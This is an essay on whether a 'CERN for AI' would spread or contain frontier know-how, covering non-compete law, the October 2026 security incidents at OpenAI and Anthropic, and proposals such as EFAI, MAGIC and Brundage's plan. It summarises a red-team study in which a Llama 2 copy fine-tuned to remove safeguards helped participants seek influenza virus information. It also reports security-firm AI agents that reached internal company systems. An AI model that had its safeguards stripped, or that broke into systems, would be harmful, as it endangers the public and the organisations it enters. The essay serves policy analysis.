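A non-compete clause bars a person from joining or founding a rival for a time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872. The rule is now section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, and its exceptions mainly cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024, state law has extended the rule to clauses that employees signed outside California. California's courts also refuse to block a move on the grounds that the new job would inevitably lead someone to use an old employer's secrets, though judges in some other states accept that argument.

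Many other places allow employers more:

- In England, courts enforce a clause that goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest.
- German law permits up to two years if the employer pays at least half of the person's former salary.
- China also sets a limit of two years, for senior and technical staff and others with confidential knowledge, and requires compensation.
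- Swiss law normally allows up to three years.

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-compete clauses nationwide, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in 2025, so whether employers can use these clauses still depends mostly on state law.

Little is publicly known about how AI developers use non-compete clauses, because employment contracts are private. The clearest case is Google DeepMind in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company held some British staff to non-competes of up to a year and paid them during that time. Six months was common for people who worked on its Gemini models.

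Waiting out a non-compete clause leaves a departing employee with less to offer, but these clauses may stop fewer moves than employers hope. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when legislators repealed an older law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to follow inventors and found that job moves fell by about 8% compared with states that still refused enforcement. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow specialities, a group that AI researchers may resemble.

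A CERN for AI under its own treaty would probably write its own staff rules, as CERN does, and could require departing staff to wait before joining an AI company. But California courts would be reluctant to enforce that rule against a former employee who moved to San Francisco. The member states might have to rely on withholding pay, or on an agreement with the companies not to hire people during the waiting period.

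### Theft and the October 2026 cases

Thieves can take any know-how that is written down or stored digitally, and someone who copies a model's weights has a working model as soon as the files finish copying. Two security cases, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, became public in October 2026. Neither company reports losing model weights.

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras had shown an engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to use, about six times that month. The company then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or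 taken weights, source code or customer data.

*Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private talks and that his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors say he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. The criminal complaint does not explain how he might have intended to use any recordings. If the charge is true, he was after insights shared in conversation, which securing the model weights would not protect.

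*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a security start-up, found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through flaws in other companies' business software. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), citing the Washington Post, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages among the data they reached. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of internal information but said source code, model weights and users' conversations with Claude were safe. It also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, had blocked access the same day, and had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

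A more malicious attacker could have used these records. Meeting transcripts and messages may contain algorithmic insights, depending on whose they are. Salaries and job offers would help a competitor decide whom to recruit and how much to offer, so stolen personnel records can lead to a loss of tacit knowledge months later. A CERN for AI would have dozens of member states and partner universities, each with its own software suppliers, so attackers might have more ways in than they would at a single company.

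### Independent rediscovery

Researchers at different laboratories read the same papers, use similar chips and face the same problems, so they often have the same ideas. Secrecy may delay this but cannot prevent it. The ideas they reach this way are algorithmic insights, and they still have to write the code and build up the skill themselves.

On 12 September 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that worked through problems at length before it answered. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for good results, but it kept the details secret. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's measure, and published its training method. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, then said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind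 o1.

That same month OpenAI also said it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Both statements may be true, since a team can find a method for itself and still train on the outputs of a rival's model. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that the approach worked. A laboratory that announces a result but hides the method still helps competitors decide what to try.

The leading companies are now so close that a secret seems to give none of them a lasting advantage in general ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and that Google's best model tied with another Anthropic model. Either companies rediscovering each other's methods or researchers moving between the three companies would produce such a tie.

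### An illustration of staff rotation

Invented figures can illustrate how much contract length affects the number of researchers who leave. Suppose a laboratory always has 1,000 researchers. If they stay for 5 years on average, about 200 leave each year, compared with about 67 if they stay for 15. Now suppose only 5% of the researchers know the whole training method, and they leave at the same rate as everyone else. About 10 people who know the whole method then leave each year if the average stay is 5 years, and about 3 if it is 15.

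What leavers know also goes out of date. If it loses half its value each year, someone who left today counts as one full equivalent, someone who left a year ago as a half, and someone who left two years ago as a quarter. The stock of useful know-how outside the laboratory grows until it loses as much each year as new leavers add. If people leave steadily through the year, the stock levels off at the yearly number of leavers divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. For 200 leavers a year, that is about 289 full equivalents. The stock reaches 144 after one year and 252 after three, then grows slowly towards that limit.

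| | 5-year stay | 15-year stay |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers per year | 200 | 67 |
| Useful stock outside, if everyone knows the method | 289 | 96 |
| Informed leavers per year, if 5% know the method | 10 | 3 |
| Useful stock outside, if 5% know the method | 14 | 5 |

Tripling the length of stay cuts the number of former staff who know the method to a third, while restricting the method to 5% of staff cuts it to a twentieth. A laboratory that wanted to guard its method would therefore gain more from restricting access to it than from keeping staff longer. If it restricted access, it could even rotate its staff as fast as CERN rotates its fellows.

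A laboratory that wanted to spread know-how would have to keep sending people out. If the first laboratory stopped all departures, the stock of know-how at work elsewhere would shrink from 289 to about 36 in three years. With a one-year non-compete clause instead, each leaver's know-how would have half its original value by the next job, and the stock would level off at about 144.

The rate of decay is the weakest assumption. If know-how took two years to lose half its value, the stock would double to about 577. Tacit knowledge probably lasts longer than that, since someone who can diagnose a failing training run can apply the skill to next year's models. But a particular trick may be worthless in six months because everyone has found it or something better has replaced it.

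The example also treats leavers as separate individuals. Suppose twenty people each know a different twentieth of the method. None counts as fully informed, but if they leave together to start a company, they take the whole method with them. They also keep their experience of working together, which a rival would have to rebuild if it hired them one at a time. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI as a group.

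The number of people who leave is an even less useful measure for an insight that fits in a sentence, because one person can pass it on. If 10 people who know the insight leave, and each independently has a 20% chance of sharing it, the chance that at least one does is about 89%. With 3 people, it is still about 49%. Long contracts and limiting access to a few people may therefore protect a complicated training system fairly well but do very little to protect its central idea.

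### When AI systems do the research

The example also assumes that know-how is in people's heads. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so more of the know-how is moving into model weights and infrastructure. This infrastructure consists of the software that launches experiments, the automated tests, and the records of what failed.

 

Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether they could automate the organisation. The result was "not yet". People are still needed for now, and those who choose the questions and judge the results take valuable know-how with them when they leave.

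But departing researchers may carry less of the practical skill. A researcher who directs a hundred AI agents may know which experiments succeeded without having written the code or watched the runs. At a university without those agents, she could explain the results but might struggle to reproduce them. In the rotation example, each of the 200 leavers would then take less know-how with them.

Stolen or released weights would be more useful if the model could do AI research, because it could help its new owner work out the missing training recipe. The owner would still need chips and data, and records of failed experiments would still save a lot of time. Any rival with a comparable model and enough chips could also rediscover methods faster by testing many ideas at once.

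Staff rotation at a CERN for AI would then spread less know-how than it does in particle physics, unless departing staff could keep using the laboratory's models and tools. Member states that wanted the benefit at home would have to negotiate for that access as well as for staff positions. Each new point of access would also give outsiders another chance to collect the models' answers or steal the weights.

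## Which proposals would spread frontier know-how on purpose?

Some supporters of a CERN for AI want it to spread its know-how by publishing its methods, opening its computers to universities and training people who then return home. Most of their plans are still only proposals, but the newest, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), has funding.

### The case for spreading

The *Public AI Policy Brief* from Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, proposes that the EU support a family of open-source foundation models (large general models that others can adapt), "deployed under democratic control", as a shared base for public-interest applications. The foundation argues that if only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems, those companies decide what the systems may do, what they cost and who gets the best version. It doubts that regulation alone will solve this problem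 in Europe, and it considers existing initiatives there fragmented and aimed largely at helping private companies enter the market.

Von der Leyen made a milder version of the case when she announced the gigafactories in February 2025. She promised that they would help all of Europe's scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", develop very large models (Process Excellence Network, *EU launches InvestAI & AI Champions initiatives, scraps AI Liability Directive*). The Commission also planned a European AI Research Council to pool resources (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative*, 2025). Shared computers would let more groups train large models, but each group would still have to learn how to train them.

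Supporters also argue that outsiders need to be able to study a model in order to check it. A researcher who can only send it questions cannot look inside it, retrain it or search its training data for the source of a fault. Companies have also become less open. The average score of major developers on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in May 2024 to 41 in December 2025, though the graders changed some of their criteria in between.

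Governments worry more about losing their researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 and estimated that about 57% of the top 2% worked in the United States. Many had grown up and studied elsewhere. When a researcher leaves, the country that paid for her education loses her skill and the students she would have taught. Amaldi had the same worry about Italy's physicists in the 1940s.

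A laboratory could address one of these concerns and ignore the others. Someone who wants to find a model's faults needs its weights and preferably its training data. A country that wants its researchers to stay needs good jobs and enough chips, and it could offer both in a laboratory that published nothing.

### Three early designs

In 2018, the European network CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE, proposed combining research centres across Europe with a central hub, where researchers at all career stages would meet and work for limited periods. The founders hoped that knowledge would flow back to the researchers' home institutions, so they did not want an elite institute with permanent scientific staff. The hub would rotate its scientists much faster than CERN rotates its staff.

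Such a hub would still need staff who remember why earlier large training runs failed. CERN keeps a permanent core to run its accelerators, and CLAIRE's hub could do the same with engineers, since its founders objected only to permanent scientists. But in frontier AI, engineers hold much of the tacit knowledge. Visitors would take little of it home unless they worked beside the engineers instead of just submitting jobs to the hub's computers.

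Hoos and Irgens, two of CLAIRE's founders, now put more weight on CERN's long-term public money and its independence, both of which favour publication. A laboratory with secure public funding does not need to sell its results, and one that ministers do not control can publish findings they dislike. The same independence would make it harder for governments to stop a publication they considered dangerous.

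LAION, a German non-profit known for its free collections of images and captions, proposed a more open laboratory in March 2023. Its petition called on the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to fund a supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would run it, and democratic institutions would oversee it. It would train open-source foundation models that anyone could study and build on. LAION argued that this would also improve safety, because many outsiders could look for faults. Two years later, the Commission chose the same number of chips for each gigafactory but did not adopt LAION's central programme of open models.

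LAION proposed restricting high-risk experiments to recognised experts in safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those for research on dangerous germs. The experts would then share their safety results with other researchers and the public. Sharing could work well for a new way to detect a fault, but it would work less well for a detailed account of how a model had helped someone attack a power grid, because the account itself would be dangerous.

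In *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022), published before the release of ChatGPT, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute with a smaller membership. The United States would lead its creation through the National Science Foundation, joined by countries that share its democratic values. Members would pool researchers, data and computing power. Restricting membership would limit who could use the computers and learn by working there, but not who could read the papers. If the institute published as universities do, Chinese developers would see its written methods on the same day as its members, whose main advantage would be the tacit knowledge they gained by working there.

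### Public AI for scientists

Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician in Montreal, is more concerned with scientists' access to AI than with teaching people to build it. In a September 2026 post on mathematician Terence Tao's blog, he proposed publicly funded frontier systems for academic research. Researchers would have free basic access through a chat window or agents that carry out longer tasks. Projects that needed many agents or a lot of computing power would have to apply, as physicists do for time on a large machine.

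He objects to relying on companies partly because scientists have to show them unfinished work. Prompts and uploaded drafts can contain new ideas, and researchers need a strong guarantee that no system will later reproduce or build on those ideas. Some researchers also handle confidential or classified data.

Koukoulopoulos also thinks competition between companies rewards speed over checking, attribution and human understanding. His example is Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years on the first improvement in over a decade to a record about gaps between prime numbers. AI-assisted efforts surpassed her result within days. He does not want anyone to withhold stronger results, but he fears that organisations with far greater resources will eclipse years of work by young scientists almost at once.

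His last objection is that access is unequal. OpenAI reached its Navier–Stokes result with an internal model that it says is significantly more capable than its public one. Mathematicians outside the company could not have bought access to it.

Free access would spread capability more than know-how. A chemist who uses a public system every day learns what it can do, but not how to train one. The institution could begin without training anything, by running an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro on public computers. Scientists would gain privacy and free use, but the model would be about three months behind the best public closed models and further behind the companies' internal ones. The institution would have to train its own models to close that gap, which would give it methods to publish and skills to teach.

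Koukoulopoulos's plan also needs some secrecy. An engineer who maintains the system might see a mathematician's half-finished proof, so the institution would have to restrict access to users' work even if it published everything about its own models. An engineer who left could tell a new employer about the training method but not about the proof.

He believes the timing is good because Canada and the EU are drawing closer and both are spending heavily on computing. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years, up to half of it for public supercomputers. The EU has invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion in public funding, and expects at least another €20 billion to follow. About six weeks after his post, *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Canadian researchers and start-ups would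 gain access to Jupiter, a German supercomputer, and other machines that the EU helps fund. But Loupia adds that Europe and Canada together still cannot match the giant American data centres.

### RAISE

The EU's RAISE scheme works mainly through existing institutions. In November 2026 the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI) won the Commission's competition to pilot the virtual institute. Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026) describes a group of 33 partner and 21 supporting institutions in 17 countries, including Japan and Canada, led by the University of Copenhagen. Both of Switzerland's federal institutes of technology are in the group, although the country had feared exclusion from Europe's plans. Work should begin on 1 January 2027, once the partners have signed the grant agreement.

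The Commission is giving ELAI €17 million over five years. Split equally among the 33 partners, that is about €103,000 a year each, roughly the cost of one researcher. It could fund exchanges and joint projects, but not a frontier training run.

ELAI is a virtual institute, so its scientists can keep their university posts, as CERN's visiting users do. Nauka w Polsce reports nothing about publication, contracts or later jobs. ELAI grew out of ELLIS, a European research network that already moves young researchers between countries. Students on the academic track of its doctoral programme have supervisors in two countries and spend at least six months abroad. If ELAI extends this practice, it could spread skills fairly well on a small budget.

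The Commission's main research programme, Horizon Europe, pays for the RAISE pilot, and its standard grant terms require immediate open access to peer-reviewed papers. Research data need only be as open as possible but as closed as necessary, and each institution normally owns the results it produces. A university could therefore publish a paper on a new model and license the weights to a company.

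RAISE also collects gifts of models, computing power, software licences, data and researcher training from companies and foundations. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first donors. A course taught by a company's engineers could pass on some of their skill. Free use of a closed model would pass on very little, and it could increase dependence on companies when Koukoulopoulos wants to reduce it.

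### EFAI

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated EFAI with the Commission. The French presidency uses that name for the whole initiative, while Telecompaper calls the laboratory the European Future AI Lab. The founders want the laboratory to take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than universities have. They describe it as open and non-profit, and say its breakthroughs should be "based on open science".

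The private founding partners behind the €800 million include the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl. Their funding averages €160 million a year, about a tenth of CERN's annual revenue. Companies may well supply most of the initial funding for what the founders call sovereign research.

The participating countries plan to give EFAI 100 million chip-hours a year on public computers for five years. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, or about a ninth of the chips in a single planned gigafactory. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so EFAI could in principle do about 36 such runs a year. But V3 dates from December 2024, DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, and an hour on an old public machine provides less computing than an hour on a new chip. EFAI should have enough computing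 power to test new ideas seriously, but probably too little to keep up with the leading companies in training general-purpose models.

"Open science" usually means that others can read and reuse a project's papers, data and code. The idea is older than any debate about model weights, and a laboratory could publish every paper, keep the weights of its best model and still call its science open. The phrase alone therefore doesn't show what EFAI will release.

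EFAI's founders plan to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which should bring more binding rules. At least three EU member states can form an EDIC for a joint digital project, and the Commission has promised to speed up the approval. EU law requires an EDIC's statutes to cover who owns infrastructure and intellectual property. Until the founders adopt such statutes, EFAI's openness is a political promise without the treaty basis that CERN's publication rule has.

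The private partners may be fairly comfortable with openness. AMD sells chips and Schwarz Digits sells cloud computing, so both can profit when more people train and run models, whoever made them. EFAI's other aims fit less easily with openness. The founders hope the laboratory will lead to new European technology companies, and someone who wants to start one may ask for exclusive rights to a method that open science would give to everybody.

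A project also can't easily be both open and sovereign. A published method reaches San Francisco and Beijing as quickly as it reaches Warsaw, so publication alone gives Europe no lead. Europe's advantage would be the people who did the work, if they still lived there. This helps explain the founders' wish to "anchor" AI talent in Europe, which would let them publish the algorithmic insight and still keep the tacit knowledge nearby.

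How widely that tacit knowledge spreads within Europe will depend on EFAI's contracts. If EFAI spends €80 million a year, half of its private money, on researchers who each cost €250,000, it can employ 320 of them. If they stay for five years on average, 64 will leave each year, or about nine for each founding country. If they stay for 15 years, about 21 will leave each year, or three for each country. The smaller founders would then gain little know-how from departing staff and would have to rely on visits and joint projects.

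Some of the people involved in EFAI already link it to other European research. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, sits on EFAI's advisory committee. IDEAS is also the only Polish partner in ELAI, and it answers to Poland's ministers for digital affairs and defence. One adviser's post does not make EFAI a military project, but its founders could rule out military work in their statutes, as CERN's founders did in their treaty.

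### How EFAI relates to the Frontier AI Initiative

EFAI is very probably the earlier European Frontier AI Initiative under a new name. All three backers of that plan also support EFAI, both plans are for a non-profit organisation, and the names share their initials and differ by one word. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, and it does not show that all 30 researchers who backed the earlier plan in January 2026 have endorsed the new one.

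The change from "Frontier" to "Future" may reflect a change of purpose. The Centre for Future Generations expected the earlier initiative to produce frontier innovations that would lead to more powerful and reliable models. EFAI's founders talk about going beyond large language models, the type of system behind today's chatbots. They may have concluded that €160 million a year would achieve more if spent on researching new approaches than on competing in the current one.

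The Centre for Future Generations, which supported the earlier plan, had already listed "appropriate security measures" among the things the plan needed to get right, along with a clear mission, a good way to share resources, capable leaders and agile governance. If EFAI inherited the plan, it also has to work out how to protect a laboratory that promises to be open.

The Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge is a separate project with a similar name. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), a group led by the Italian company Domyn will build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages. Anyone should be able to use the model, but mostly the consortium's engineers will gain experience from training it. EFAI could instead spread fewer finished models and more trained people.

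### What people could do after leaving

No known version of these plans would stop departing staff from joining a company. CLAIRE's founders expected visitors to return home, and people who work from their own universities under RAISE stay there. EFAI's founders want people to start companies, so a general non-compete clause would defeat one of the laboratory's purposes. They could temporarily bar people from joining only the largest AI developers, but even that would make EFAI less attractive to applicants who want to keep that option.

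EFAI would have less freedom than CERN to write its own staff rules. An EDIC is a body under EU law, but the law of the country where it has its seat governs many matters that EU law doesn't cover. EFAI's power to impose a waiting period would therefore probably depend on that country's employment law. In Germany, for example, it would have to pay people while they waited.

Without such limits, some of the know-how would go to the companies that already have the most. A researcher could spend four years at EFAI at public expense and then take what she had learned to Google DeepMind. Europe would still have her papers and the colleagues she had trained, so the money would not be wasted. But if most of her colleagues did the same, power would not spread very far.

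### The danger of misuse

Open work at the frontier also reaches people who would misuse it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that some models would soon be too dangerous to release in full. It suggested that developers could achieve many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving selected researchers deeper access.

An early experiment illustrates the worry. Gopal and colleagues (2023) asked hackathon participants to pose as people who wanted to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. Meta's open Llama 2 model usually refused to help. The researchers had also trained a copy further to remove its safeguards. That copy cooperated, and some participants obtained nearly all the key information they would have needed. But the experiment had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not measure how much the model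 added to what was already easy to find.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. At the time, they found too little evidence to determine that risk for most kinds of misuse.

The best reply on behalf of EFAI and similar laboratories also rests on marginal risk. They start behind the frontier, so for some years they would mostly release what others had already released. A criminal gains nothing from a European model if he can download a better one from a Chinese company.

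This reply depends more on the laboratory's distance from the best open-weight model than on its distance from the closed frontier. Suppose the best open model is four months behind the best closed one. A public laboratory that is twelve months behind the closed frontier can release its weights without giving anyone a more capable general model. If it narrows that gap to three months, each release gives the public a model one month ahead of what it would otherwise have.

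The laboratory could also reach that point while staying twelve months behind the frontier. If the other open-weight developers stopped releasing models, their lag would grow by a month every month. After eight months, it would equal the laboratory's, and the laboratory's next model would be the most capable one anybody could download. Chinese companies now release many of the strongest open models, so a decision by the Chinese government or a few of those companies could make a cautious European laboratory the main source of more capable open models.

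*Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) reports researchers' judgment that Europe's best chance of catching up lies in specific applications of AI. A laboratory could be a year behind in general-purpose models and still lead the world in a specialised one, such as a model that designs proteins. The reply would then fail for that model, which might concern one of the more dangerous subjects.

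The reply is weakest for new ideas. EFAI's founders want research that goes beyond today's models, and nobody else will have released a method that EFAI discovers first. An insight that makes training much cheaper would help small universities, but it would also help criminals with modest budgets and every company with more chips than EFAI. DeepSeek was months behind OpenAI in reasoning models when it published its training method for R1, and other developers still learned from that method.

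Supporters who hope EFAI will succeed therefore cannot rely on this reply. If EFAI works as planned, it will produce first-rate results within its five years of funding, and some of them may be unsafe to publish. Its seven founding countries and their private partners could agree now on who would decide to withhold a result, and on what grounds. Agreeing would be harder once the result existed and one of them wanted to use it.

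## Which proposals would keep it inside one secure laboratory?

Other supporters of a CERN for AI think the danger of misuse is a reason to keep the most capable systems, and the know-how behind them, inside one heavily guarded laboratory. They disagree about who should run the laboratory, whether similar work elsewhere should be illegal, and how much the laboratory should tell the public.

### The case for containment

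If advanced AI could cause mass harm, every organisation that can build it is another place where an accident or theft could happen. Suppose five companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 5% chance of having its model stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 23%. If a single laboratory with equally good security held the only such model, the chance would be 5%. The same arithmetic applies to accidents and recklessness. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several developers determines the outcome for everyone.

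The leading companies are now so close in ability that one could lose its place by stopping for two months to investigate a worrying test result. Brundage argues that a single project far ahead of the rest could take that time, and that a small rival could not catch up even if it ignored safety completely. He also thinks that splitting talent among companies wastes rare skills, because the best security engineer in the field works for only one company, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model.

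### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the strictest design, in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They think inspecting a finished model is too late, because its abilities may grow rapidly during training, so an overseer must be able to watch the training and stop it.

The monopoly would depend on banning large training runs everywhere else. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any run above a set limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By common estimates, OpenAI had already used about 20 times that many to train GPT-4. Member states would also track advanced chips and refuse to sell them to non-member countries. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would remain legal. EFAI, Europe's open laboratory,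 could exceed the limit many times over with its planned computing time, so it would have to give up large training runs or join MAGIC.

MAGIC would keep its sensitive computers off the internet and protect its site with biometric locks, cameras and patrols. Scientists' work would be compartmentalized, and they would undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar AI projects after they left.

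The proposal cites CERN as evidence that such controls are common, stating in a footnote that CERN scientists who work with classified information need a SECRET-level clearance. The footnote gives no source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the openness that CERN's treaty requires, so it is not good evidence that CERN vets its researchers.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose checking MAGIC's research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states, because a safety method can also make AI more capable. For example, MAGIC might find a way to get the same ability from a smaller opaque model by surrounding it with parts that people understand. If that method got out, someone could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more powerful. Member states would fund the laboratory and instead receive products such as new medicines, and later a share of the economic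 gains, but they would learn little about how to make those products.

The ban would probably restrain departing staff more than their contracts would. Someone who left MAGIC for a company in a member state could not legally train a large model there, even without a non-compete clause. The clause would matter most if she moved to a country outside the agreement, where MAGIC would have the least power to enforce it.

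But leaks would also weaken the ban. If a former employee revealed a method that cut the computing needed for a given ability to a tenth, a company could stay within the legal limit and build a model that used to require ten times as much computing. MAGIC would have to cut the limit to a tenth to restore the old protection. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that better methods could undermine their limit and propose lowering it over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, on widely available hardware. If they are right, even a well-run monopoly could only delay the spread of dangerous AI.

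Hausenloy and colleagues openly admit several costs:

- **Safety research could slow down.** They think that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress than one central laboratory. They would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, although it would be harder to secure and control.
- **Including more countries could weaken security.** They would like to recruit from around the world but may have to be selective. Their compromise is to have many countries join the ban while only a few carefully chosen people work on the most advanced research.
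- **Governments may not agree to it.** Their paper leaves aside whether such a ban is politically feasible.

The harm to safety research is especially serious because MAGIC exists to make AI safe. If one laboratory needed ten years to solve a problem that many laboratories could solve in five, the ban would have to hold for twice as long, while leaks and better methods steadily weakened it.

### Brundage's four steps

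Brundage wants companies and countries to combine their efforts voluntarily, in a set order. His project would begin with a small coalition and grow, without an international ban at the start.

The first step is to build secure chips and data centres. In December 2024 he wrote that the largest AI data centres were insecure and the secure ones were small. Companies could begin by sharing a site, power supply and guards while keeping their chips separate, so they would not yet have to share any AI methods. He wants to reach the highest of the five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, defined for protecting model weights. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) judged that no company had yet reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

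The second step is joint safety work. Competitors would test each other's models for weaknesses and agree on how much risk to accept before building more capable ones. Outside scientists could study the inner workings of the best models on site or through special connections, without receiving the weights. The partners could publish or sell some of their discoveries along the way.

The partners would combine their computing power, engineers and algorithmic secrets only in the third step, to build much more capable systems. In the fourth, they would distribute the benefits through remote access, secure data centres abroad and perhaps open weights, mostly for weaker versions of their models. Brundage puts security first because he expects thieves, including reckless ones, to steal the new capabilities otherwise.

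Brundage expects AI progress to accelerate in the third step. The partners could move computing power from safety research to building better models. No company has most of the relevant chips, so a combined project could train a much larger system. Companies sometimes surprise each other with what they publish, which suggests that each knows things the others don't. A project meant to make caution easier would therefore speed up the technology, at least for a while. Brundage accepts this because a large lead would let the partners stop when a test went badly. His reasoning depends on keeping the new methods from rivals.

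To limit leaks, Brundage would try dividing the algorithmic secrets by subject. One team might know how to train a model on large amounts of text, another how to improve it by trial and reward, and another how to run it cheaply. Someone who left would know only one part, which would reduce what he calls the "blast radius" of a leak. He wants to try this on a small scale first because it would go against the researchers' culture and might make outsiders distrust the project. If dividing the secrets failed, the project would have to rely on having more chips than its rivals.

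Brundage also warns against too much secrecy. The weights must stay secret, but if the project also hid its security design, outside experts could not point out flaws in the design. Other countries might also see a secret project as an attempt to get ahead of them, and speed up their own work. He wants the public to know who can see the models and who can change their goals. He also wants staff to be able to expose false statements by the leadership. An employee of MAGIC who exposed such statements might risk prison, unless its secrecy agreements made an exception.

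His plan does not restrict where people may work after leaving. It relies on limiting what each of them knows.

### Alliances led by the United States

Belfield thinks CERN is a poor model for a frontier AI laboratory because its research has no significant military use. As a model, he prefers the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States led, allies shared the cost, and a private company did much of the work. The partnership he proposes would bring together the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. He considers a joint laboratory with China neither feasible nor desirable.

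The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. Belfield writes that employees at secure government sites may need to be citizens, or even native-born, and to have no close friends or relatives in hostile countries. Vetting can cover their finances, drug use and sexual preferences. They may need permission to attend a conference abroad and may have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects the highest levels of security to severely affect recruitment and retention, and to slow research.

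Vetting could also push know-how out of the laboratory. A strict citizenship rule would exclude some of the foreign researchers who now build frontier models in the United States. Unless the partnership found them other work, some would take their know-how to its competitors.

The laboratory could let allied countries use its finished models by keeping the weights and answering requests from users abroad, or by sending the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country. Engineers at a licensed organisation would learn how to adapt the models to local needs, but not how to train the originals. Belfield wants inspectors to check that nobody passes on a copy or trains it to do something dangerous.

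His partnership would publish selectively. It could share edited risk assessments and test results with China to show that it was not preparing a surprise, while keeping its methods secret. He thinks too much secrecy would be dangerous and partly blames secrecy for Cold War panics such as the false American belief in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

Belfield would have chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it. The proposal would not prohibit companies from training frontier models. They could join the partnership, build smaller models or wait for older chips.

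The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a similar alliance in *An international project to develop AGI*, a January 2026 note from Forethought, which researches the arrival of very capable AI. He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite system. The alliance's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Member states would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's suggested limit. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models.

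Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and giving each founding country a part. Nobody could use the weights unless at least six of the nine founders agreed. This could stop the United States from seizing a finished model, but it would protect the know-how much less. The hired company's engineers would still know how the model was made, and with enough chips they could train another.

MacAskill expects an international project to attract talented people who would hesitate to work for the US government alone, and to make them more willing to accept burdensome security. But he also lists the larger number of participants as a security disadvantage. His draft treaty sets no terms for staff who leave, and it makes releasing a model's weights a major decision that needs a two-thirds vote.

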